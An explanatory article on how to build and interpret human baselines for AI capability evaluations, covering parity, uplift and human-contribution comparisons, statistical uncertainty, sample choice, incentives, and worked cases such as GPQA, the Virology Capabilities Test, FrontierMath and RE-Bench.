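# Human baselines in AI capability evaluations: how to construct and interpret them

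## What a human baseline is and what it can be compared with

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance on the same task. Evaluators usually test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark score means little alone, so researchers use human scores to interpret it. For example, 70 correct answers out of 100 would be mediocre on a driving theory test but extraordinary on a list of open research problems. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working without people, passes a human baseline. Many benchmarks lack one, however. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that handle images and text. Of these,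 49 give a human baseline, and just one of those 49 states a time limit for the participants.

In trials, "baseline" can also mean the participants' own scores before the experiment starts, or the scores of a comparison group that never gets the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two are not equivalent, partly because people can improve through practice alone. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which uses "control condition" only for the comparison group within a single study. The control condition specifies what that group may use, such as the internet without AI, and the group's score can also serve as a human baseline for the AI on its own.

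### Help and skill

Baselines differ in the help that people may use. In an unaided baseline, people work without help from reference material, software or AI, as in a closed-book exam. A tool-assisted baseline allows ordinary tools such as web search, reference works and software, but no generative AI. An AI-assisted baseline adds a specified AI system to these tools.

Changing which tools people may use can change the ability that a test measures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of questions about historical events, which test memory without internet access but search with it. For tests of general cognitive ability, the paper proposes giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. This rule is less obviously right for questions about work. Lawyers and engineers rarely work without looking things up, and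 an employer wants to know how the AI compares with a professional under normal working conditions.

It has also become hard to separate ordinary tools from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI. They had to direct the group without AI to Google's "Web" tab because the normal results page can include AI-written overviews. Similarly, a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so any gain from Copilot is a gain over the tools they already had. A baseline is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tools available to participants, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, calls for.

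The people in a baseline may be novices, working professionals or leading experts. Each group can work with any of the three levels of help, so a single test has at least nine possible baselines, and the term "human level" doesn't specify which one is meant. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report the percentage of that sample whom the AI outscores. An AI at the 99th percentile could still trail most specialists in a field, because few of them would be in the sample. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator plans extra precautions, are similarly vague because they mention expert-level work without specifying whether the experts have AI.

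### Three differences

Suppose an evaluator has three scores on the same tasks: people without AI, people with AI, and the AI alone. Three subtractions are possible.

- Parity comparison = AI alone − people without AI
- Uplift = people with AI − people without AI
- Human contribution = people with AI − the same AI alone

Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) put the same comparisons in terms of probability in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* *H* is the share of cases that the person alone gets right, *A* is the share that the AI alone gets right, and *F* is the share of final decisions that are correct when both judgments are available. The AI has an advantage if *A* > *H*. The pair shows "synergy" only if *F* exceeds both *H* and *A*, which means that uplift and human contribution are both positive.

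The parity comparison equals uplift minus human contribution, or *A* − *H* = (*F* − *H*) − (*F* − *A*), provided that the people, the tools and the AI stay the same throughout. Any two of these differences determine the third, but one alone doesn't determine the other two. Most published experiments report only one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes on people working with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, and only 171 of them came with a measurement of the AI alone.

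The human contribution, *F* − *A*, is the share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final decision was right, minus the share where the AI was right and the final decision was wrong. A person therefore improves on the AI only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they overturn right ones.

Whether an AI could replace a worker on a task depends mostly on parity, meaning whether the AI scores at least as well as the worker. Human contribution, meaning how much a worker improves on the AI's results, serves as a check. An AI that outscores professionals may do better still when working with one, in which case an employer who removes the professional loses accuracy. Neither measure accounts for cost, liability or the parts of a job that the test leaves out.

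To measure whether AI speeds workers up, an uplift study compares skilled people using AI with a control group of skilled people using their normal tools. The score is often hours or output per week instead of correct answers. Kulveit and colleagues complain that the field often treats the performance of AI working alone as the only thing worth studying. They want more tests of people and AI together, but would keep tests of AI alone as a fast and cheap screen.

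Misuse risk also depends on uplift, but among people who don't already have the skill to do the harmful thing. Their control condition is whatever they could use without the new model, and the danger the model adds is its marginal risk. Kulveit and colleagues class tests for dangerous capabilities as tests of a human-AI team, and write that focusing on the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". That is true only if the human improves on what the AI can do alone. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, AI systems alone often outscored the novices who used them. The AI's own score is more worrying in those cases, because a novice who learned to copy its answers would match it.

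### An invented example

In a made-up example with 100 problems, an unaided expert solves 40, an expert with web search solves 55, and a novice with web search solves 15. The AI alone solves 70. With both the AI and web search, an expert solves 68 and a novice solves 45.

| Comparison | Subtraction | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, against the unaided expert | 70 − 40 | +30 |
| Parity, against the expert with web | 70 − 55 | +15 |
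| Parity, against the novice with web | 70 − 15 | +55 |
| Uplift for the expert, over web | 68 − 55 | +13 |
| Uplift for the novice, over web | 45 − 15 | +30 |
| Human contribution of the expert | 68 − 70 | −2 |
| Human contribution of the novice | 45 − 70 | −25 |
| Novice with AI against the unaided expert | 45 − 40 | +5 |
| Novice with AI against the expert with web | 45 − 55 | −10 |
| Novice with AI against the expert with AI | 45 − 68 | −23 |

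The AI beats experts here under both kinds of help, but its lead falls from 30 points to 15 when the experts can search the web.

"The AI helps experts" is also true, because the expert scores 13 points higher with the AI than with web search. An evaluator who subtracted the unaided score instead would report a gain of 28 points, wrongly crediting the AI with the 15 points that web search provides by itself. The expert with the AI still scores 2 points lower than the AI alone. That could happen if the expert corrected 8 of the AI's 30 failures but rejected 10 of its 70 correct answers. If the expert with the AI had scored 80, the AI's lead over the expert with web search would still be 15 points, but the case for letting the AI work alone would be much weaker, because the pair would beat it by 10.

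Whether the AI makes novices into experts depends on which experts they are compared with. With the AI, the novice's score triples, the largest uplift in the table, and is higher than that of an expert working from memory but lower than that of an expert with a browser. If experts get the AI too, the novice trails by 23 points, compared with 40 when both have only the web. In the real scores that Zhang and colleagues report, the result also varies by test. Novices with AI averaged 0.277 on a virology test where experts with the internet averaged 0.222, but 0.253 on a molecular biology test where the experts averaged 0.325.

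A medical experiment has all the elements of the invented one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 generalist physicians in the United States to write management plans for cases that normally go to a specialist. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, so uplift was positive. But physicians with AI often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.

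Human contribution can also be positive. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap on programming tasks: AI alone passed 0.67%, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. That makes parity −18 points, uplift +12 and human contribution +30. But Luo and colleagues kept a type of task only if AI systems had already failed nearly every instance of it, so a positive human contribution was close to certain in advance. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the tasks or people in a study differ from those left out. The +30 applies to work at the edge of what those models could do, and is weak evidence about programming in general.

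### Chance, measurement and reach

Randomisation means that chance decides who gets the AI. Human baselines in uplift studies need it because people who choose to use AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who do not, and simply comparing the two groups would count that difference as an effect of the AI. Wu and colleagues also had every physician work under every condition, in a balanced order, so that each served as their own comparison. Some physicians with access to AI did not use it, however, which makes the effect of offering AI smaller than the effect among those who used it. Randomisation is less useful in a parity comparison, because participants cannot be assigned to be human or AI. Such a comparison depends more on giving both sides the same tasks under comparable conditions.

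A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, explain it by repetition: if researchers ran the same study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Baselines need intervals because human samples are often small and a headline can hang on a few points. For two scores *p* and *q*, written as fractions of *n* problems each, an approximate interval for the difference is

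(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*].

In the invented example this gives a margin of about 13 points for most comparisons. The expert's human contribution of −2 could be anything from −15 to +11, so those data cannot settle whether the expert helps or hinders the AI. The expert's uplift of 13 runs from just below zero to 26. The novice's uplift of 30 runs from 18 to 42 and is hard to explain by luck. These margins reflect only the limited number of problems. One person stands behind each human score, and another expert might have solved 35 or 65. (Matching the scores problem by problem could narrow the intervals somewhat.)

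"No significant uplift" means that a study failed to rule out zero uplift, which is common in small studies even when the AI helps a great deal. The expert's uplift of 13 points on 100 problems, for example, just misses statistical significance by the usual test, but the interval still allows a gain of 26 points. In a large study, readers can make the reverse mistake of taking a significant uplift for a large one, since, as McKinney and colleagues point out, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

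Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Comparisons with a human baseline require it because a person and an AI can reach the same score in different ways, for instance when the questions were in the AI's training data but the person had never seen them. Studies of uplift require it too. If a study uses word count to measure writing quality, an AI that makes people write more words will appear to improve their writing.

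External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Baselines need it because the people who rely on them nearly always care about workers, jobs or attackers outside the study. A law student may stand in for a lawyer who costs too much to recruit, and a written question may stand in for laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the second substitution directly by having novices work in a physical laboratory, and concluded that strong AI results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much the same systems help with the physical work.

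## Choosing, testing and reporting the human sample

Most language-model benchmarks come without a human score. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 32.4% compared AI with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because reviewers who independently coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Existing baselines are often poorly described. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 49 image benchmarks with a human score do not give the number of people tested.

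Anyone who collects a human baseline has to decide whom to test, under what conditions, and how to combine their results into one score. Several of these decisions can change that score by more than the gap between the human and AI scores.

### Whom to test

The right population depends on the claim the baseline has to support. Burnell and colleagues want to know how close AI is to human cognition in general, which they divide into ten faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning. They propose a representative sample of adults because many abilities develop fully only in adulthood, and they require an upper secondary education because schooling sharpens abilities that people use in real situations. In this scheme, an AI that scores below the median adult on even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one that scores above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample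 on each.

A general sample also suits questions whose answers depend only on what people think, such as whether a remark is ironic. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on social and moral judgment and common sense. On average, people agreed with the benchmarks' official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, slightly worse than coin-flipping. An AI that matched the official answers perfectly would therefore often disagree with people. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing AI with the full range of human answers, except in fields such as theorem proving, where copying human errors would be pointless.

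Experts are the right sample when the claim is about work that only trained people can do. Most adults would do badly on questions about growing viruses, so an AI could easily beat them without being much use in a laboratory. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore says experts are usually the most informative comparison. It also says reports should specify the experts' field, since an expert in one part of a problem can be mediocre at another. In its invented sample report, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them.

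Recruitment then determines who in the population takes the test. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a San Francisco testing centre on small puzzle games with no written rules. Participants varied in age, income and education, but ARC Prize did not balance the sample demographically and tested only people who could get there for a 90-minute session. The study therefore shows that ordinary people can solve the games, but not at what percentile of all adults an AI would rank.

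Online studies screen participants more heavily. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used 424 fact-checkers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. They came from a pool with experience of evaluating AI, and researchers had accepted at least 80% of their earlier work. Filters like these probably raise the score above an average adult's, as do attention checks, easy questions that catch people who aren't reading. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend such checks because careless answers are poor evidence of ability. They also recommend excluding members of the research team, whose ideas about how to do the task could skew the results.

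A small sample makes the human score unreliable, though it does not raise or lower the score on average. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. Cowley and colleagues note that a well-known claim of an image classifier surpassing human performance relied on a single human annotator.

### Pay, practice and time

People who have no reason to try hard will score below their ability, and some bonus schemes make this worse. ARC Prize paid about $130 per session plus $5 for each game solved, and had used a similar scheme for an earlier set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC AGI 2 Human Baseline Surpassed Updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that because the ARC-AGI-2 sessions had a fixed length, participants earned most by abandoning hard puzzles quickly. Suppose 20 more minutes on a hard puzzle would give someone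 a 30% chance of solving it, worth $1.50 on average. Spending that time on two new puzzles, with a 50% chance of solving each, would be worth $5 on average.

Prizes for the winner can also discourage other participants. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark on which people and language models solve cases, paid double to the best player in each case. The researchers suspect that players who expected to lose stopped trying, and they suggest a more graded reward. Players who took 75 minutes per case scored 0.60 higher on average than those who took 50, a large difference when the average score was 1.43. But the slower players may have been better at the task, so this doesn't prove that more effort would have raised everyone's score.

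Instructions and practice usually favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which human participants get instructions and practice trials while the AI is tested "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize removed this advantage by giving people and AI the same short introduction and list of possible actions. Each person played each game only once, because the benchmark measures how efficiently someone learns an unfamiliar game. People who had practised would presumably need fewer moves and set a tougher standard. Misunderstood instructions can lower the human score, so Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study first.

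Time limits can have large effects on human accuracy. *HumanVQA* showed people pictures either for 80 milliseconds, long enough for a glimpse, or for as long as they liked, and put the question either before or after the picture. Free viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 points over a glimpse. Seeing the question first added another 5.2 points when people had time to look, but only 1.8 when they did not. Between the worst and best conditions, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 81.0% overall, and by 24 points on one benchmark. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, but six beat people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

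### Tools and scoring

Allowing more tools usually raises the human score. Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems together with their built-in tools, such as web search, because separating a model from its tools is becoming impractical. Their rule is that people get the same tools, so if a developer adds web search to its product, people in the baseline should be allowed to use it too.

A score labelled a "human baseline" can come from people who had access to AI, the most important tool to account for. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses the label for the scores of fact-checkers who could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. The study disabled copying and pasting, which made AI less convenient to use, but it was still available. These scores are closer to an AI-assisted baseline, except that participants could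 choose which AI to use, and subtracting them from an AI's score does not give a parity comparison.

Humans and models have to be scored the same way, with the same answer format. In *HumanVQA*, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when questions that had been limited to two answer options were given their original two to five. Part of that drop is due to fewer lucky guesses. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, has an easier format that asks for a single correct option and a harder one that asks for every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the easier format, but in the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

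Reed and colleagues also show how easily humans and models can end up being compared on different versions of a test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added some from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But they note that the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, which favours the AI.

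Errors in the answer key also distort the comparison. When the key is wrong, careful people lose marks for answering correctly, whereas an AI whose training data included the benchmark may have learned the key's answer.

### Mean, best and team

The same people can produce very different baselines depending on how researchers combine their scores. The mean or median describes a typical person, while the best score describes the strongest person who happened to take part. A team score pools several people's results, for example by majority vote or by counting a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it.

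ARC-AGI-2's leaderboard listed a human panel at 100% because at least two people had at least partly solved each puzzle, out of an average of nine or ten who tried it. *ARC AGI 2 Human Baseline Surpassed Updated* calculates that the average participant solved 53% or less of the puzzles used to score AI, and reports no known case of anyone solving them all. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which was far above the average participant but 15 points below the listed human score.

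The rule that two people must solve a puzzle is also less demanding than it looks. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, at least two of nine randomly chosen people will solve it about 26% of the time. A designer who starts with many such puzzles will keep about a quarter of them and can truthfully call each one human-solvable.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the same rule, and ARC Prize excluded or revised games that proved too hard. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games applies to the group as a whole. In its published results for 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

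ARC Prize scores AI by comparing the number of moves it takes on each level with a human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best player, but ARC Prize switched to the median after finding that one lucky early choice could set a standard that good play could not match. The formula squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so an AI that needs twice as many moves scores 25% for the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 moves, and an AI takes 36. The AI scores 44% against the second-best player and 69% against the median. In practice, the switch and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised overall scores by only about half a point.

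### Ten experts and a model at 68%

Suppose ten experts take a test and average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points (a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average). The standard error of the average is

15 ÷ √10 ≈ 4.7 points.

With only ten people, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, because the spread is also estimated from the sample. The margin is therefore about 11 points, and the interval runs from 49% to 71%.

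If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten should score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or 83%. The expected top score is 73% with three experts and 98% with a hundred, so an evaluator can raise a "best human" baseline by testing more people. Burnell and colleagues discuss requiring an AI to match the highest human score, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

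Suppose a model scores 68%, 8 points above the average of these ten experts. That is some evidence that it would beat the average of all such experts, but 68% lies inside the interval, so the experts' true average could be higher than the model's score. The evaluator also can't rule out that the model has expert-level ability, which matters more if the test is about weapons. It would be wrong to claim that the model is better than the best experts, because its score is 15 points below the expected top score among ten experts.

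A percentile is more informative than any of these labels. If the true average is 60%, a score of 68% beats about 70% of experts. At the ends of the interval for that average, it would beat about 90% or 42% of them. The model's score is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 9 points on a 100-question test.

A team might also beat the model even if its average member does not. If nine people each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 73% of the time. Real experts share training and misconceptions, so voting would probably improve their accuracy less.

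With 16 experts and the same average and spread, the top of the interval would fall to about 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gap, the evaluator would need about 30. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends calculating the sample size this way before the study, though in a narrow field it may be too hard or expensive to recruit that many specialists.

### What a developer should report

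*STREAM (ChemBio)* has three baseline criteria for developers that tested people and two for those that did not. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a requirement for full credit.

| Item | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | Number of people and their qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
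| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and important differences from the AI's test |
| Testing conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, time actually spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| No baseline: reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as the sources consulted or a rough cost |
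| No baseline: substitute | Another way to interpret the AI's score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The details about people have to appear in the developer's own report even if another organisation ran the baseline.

A developer without a human baseline will usually need one of two justifications. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, for example if the task involves making a prohibited substance. Or a human baseline may be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or weaker AI models already score far above experts.

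The developer then has to offer something else to compare the score with. A developer whose model is behind the leading ones can compare it with a stronger model. Alternatively, a panel of specialists can decide in advance which scores would be worrying. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that comparisons between models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks only a little more capable than the last even as the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

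These criteria cover only reporting. A developer could test three tired graduate students for 20 minutes, describe this fully and get full credit for the human sample and testing conditions. The description would still help readers see that the result is weak evidence.

The proposal by Burnell and colleagues is stricter about the study itself because it fixes the population and requires identical conditions for people and AI, whereas *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets these differ if the developer discloses important differences. Ordinary adults would set too low a baseline for biological weapons, while a sample of virologists would be unrepresentative for attention or everyday reasoning, even if the developer disclosed it.

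### Equal conditions or best conditions

Testing people and AI models under identical conditions helps rule out explanations other than ability for a gap in their scores. If only the AI had web search, for example, the gap could come from the search engine. But the same conditions can suit one side better than the other. People get tired, forget things and can have trouble seeing small details on a screen, while AI models can fail because of the wording of a prompt or the required answer format.

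Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of anxiety. According to the paper, researchers readily use the distinction to discount an AI's successes but rarely to excuse its failures. A comparison of competence should test humans and AI systems in conditions that let both show what they can do.

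Pictures with tiny details are a good test of the two positions. On V*, a benchmark of such pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in *HumanVQA* scored only 60.6%, even when they read the question first and had unlimited time. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been impossible to make out. The two scores come from different sets of questions and answer formats, so the gap is only a rough guide. But giving people and models the same image doesn't guarantee that both can make out its details. *HumanVQA* recommends letting people zoom in on such images, or else labelling their score as limited by the display.

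Cowley and colleagues show how to match conditions without treating both sides identically. They compared how well people and an image classifier learn a new category from one example. People could have used their knowledge of familiar objects, so the researchers invented meaningless ones. The classifier could store images perfectly, so the researchers gave people blurred reminders of what they had seen. On easy trials, people scored 94.6% and the classifier 92.7% for categories with five examples. For the category with one example, people scored 95.8% and the classifier 54.4%. Because people had reminders and no relevant experience, this gap is much easier to attribute to a difference in learning from a single example.

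If each side instead gets its best conditions, there is no obvious place to stop improving them. An evaluator can always pay people more, give them another day or recruit better specialists, and their best tools might include another AI. Effort can also be uneven. If engineers spend weeks improving an AI's prompts while the people get an hour and a small fee, the AI's lead partly reflects the difference in time and money spent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that if people do badly because of poor conditions, the baseline is too low and the AI looks more dangerous than it is.

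Cowley and colleagues' approach is better for claims about a particular ability. It uses the same tasks and scoring for people and models, and adjusts for handicaps unrelated to that ability. Realistic best conditions are more relevant to claims about what AI could do in a workplace or for an attacker, provided the evaluator reports the time and money spent on each side. If the budget allows, evaluators can test people under more than one set of conditions and see whether the answer changes. In *HumanVQA*, six models beat people under every viewing condition, including the one most favourable to people. Another seven won only against people with less time or information, so whether those models are "better than humans" depends on the protocol.

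## Tests and contests taken by both people and AI

The most direct way to test whether AI matches people is to give both the same questions, or the same open-ended task with the same budget of time or money. Question sets are easy to score because they have an answer key. Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but the evaluator has to decide how much AI computing equals an hour of human effort.

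### GPQA and the effect of filtering

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question.

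AI developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Two experts independently attempted each GPQA question, and Diamond keeps only those that both experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Filtering this way distorts the scores of the people whose answers it uses. The experts score 100% on Diamond by definition, and the non-experts score below their real ability because the filter keeps the questions on which they were unlucky.

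Suppose three non-experts try every question, each with a 34% chance of getting any question right, and the designer keeps only the questions that at most one of them solved. Those three would score about 20% on the remaining questions, even though these are no harder than the discarded ones. Three new non-experts would score about 34%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the filter also keeps some that are harder for non-experts, and a new group would probably score somewhere between the original group's score on GPQA Diamond and 34%.

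The same filter also raises experts' scores. If experts have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the set and a 40% chance in the other, they average 65%. But a new expert would average about 82% on the questions that two earlier experts both solved. The 65% from the full set is therefore too low a baseline for Diamond. A model that scored 75% on Diamond would beat that baseline by 10 points but might still score lower than experts on the same questions.

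The best models now score above all of these estimates for a typical expert, though the size of their lead depends on which estimate one uses. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

### A virology test on which experts score 22%

Götting and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of laboratory troubleshooting in *Virology Capabilities Test*. They let expert virologists use the internet, so this is a tool-assisted baseline. They also gave each virologist questions tailored to their own specialities, which favours the humans. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them.

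A score also depends on which questions it covers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model that took only the text questions, uses an expert score of 21.1%. That score covers the 107 of 279 questions in the version used that need no images. The two expert averages are nearly the same in this case, but the AI's text-only score doesn't measure how well it would read a photograph of a cell culture.

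Virologists scored only 22% in large part because of the test's harder format, in which test-takers must select every true statement and get no credit for a partly right answer, so the score doesn't show that they know little virology. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert gets the whole question right about 22% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 44% judges about 85% of the statements correctly, so it has twice the expert's score but is only about 11 points more accurate on each statement.

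"Twice as good as experts" is a misleading summary of either the all-or-nothing scores or the accuracy per statement. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if one bad step ruins an experiment, while accuracy per statement is a better measure of the gap in knowledge between the model and the experts.

Some biology benchmark tasks have also become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. They found that many tasks no longer provide information about what new models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks they consider relevant to real-world risks. A human average over the whole benchmark is then a poor comparison. Experts' scores on the hard tasks alone would be more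 useful, provided the evaluator didn't choose those tasks based on which ones the experts failed.

### The average team or any team

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that range in difficulty from upper-undergraduate level to a level that challenges Fields Medal winners. The research group Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for its study *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* About 40 people took part, including exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours to attempt 23 problems, with internet access.

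The average team solved about 19% of the problems. All the teams combined solved about 35%, counting each problem that at least one team solved. o4-mini-medium, the best AI system on FrontierMath at the time, solved about 22%.

With 23 problems, the AI's lead over the average team amounts to less than one problem. The margin of error on the AI's score alone is about 17 points, so the contest is effectively a tie. The 13-point gap to the combined score is also within that margin, but that comparison has two larger difficulties. The combined score pools about 180 hours of human work, while one team put in about 20, and it assumes that someone can tell which team is right. A customer who hired all eight teams and got several different answers would need a way to check them to achieve the combined score.

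The natural comparison for a score that counts problems solved by any of eight human teams is one that counts problems solved in any of eight AI attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one attempt and 43% with eight. These results come from a larger problem set and a later model than those in the contest, so they don't settle who won. But the 14-point gain is close to the 16-point gap between the average team and all eight teams combined. An evaluator who pools the human results but not the AI results therefore gives people an advantage of roughly that size.

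Current models are far ahead of o4-mini. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The teams in the contest were given different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable with that figure, but it seems very unlikely that any of them could solve nearly all of Tier 4 in an afternoon.

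### Judgments with no answer key

For abilities that can't be tested with an answer key, evaluators use experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The 77% human figure is an estimate based on how often experts agree with one another. If two equally good judges make independent mistakes and agree on 77% of pairs, each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. If each label came from one such judge, a perfect model would match only about 87% of the labels, because it would be marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. Independent mistakes lower the human figure, but shared biases raise it, because experts who all overrate fashionable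 topics will often agree on the wrong proposal.

The test is also small, with only 92 pairs. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. It is clearly below 77%, if that estimate is about right. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The apparent decline since August could be noise, but the results show no sign that models improved on this test while they advanced quickly in mathematics and programming.

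### Contests with a time budget

On open-ended tasks, whether people or AI rank higher can depend on when the contest stops. The clearest example is *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The tasks have continuous scores, based for instance on how fast a program runs, so participants can keep improving their work until time runs out. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and compared them with attempts by AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

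| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The 32 hours are the total for four people's separate attempts, of which only the best counts. No expert worked on a task for 32 hours, so the last row is weak evidence about projects that take one person most of a week. An expert who continued for another 24 hours might have got much further than four people who each started from scratch, or might have run out of ideas.

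Agents start quickly because they write code faster than people and already know the standard methods. In a note on optimisation tasks, METR (2026) explains why they then fall behind by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, so a second $1,000 run finds few left, even if the first run beat a person. People are slower but can reach higher, so they pull ahead once the easy improvements are gone.

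RE-Bench tested models from 2024, and newer models can get much further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This result applies only to the people tested and the time they had, so a leading specialist given a month might still do better.

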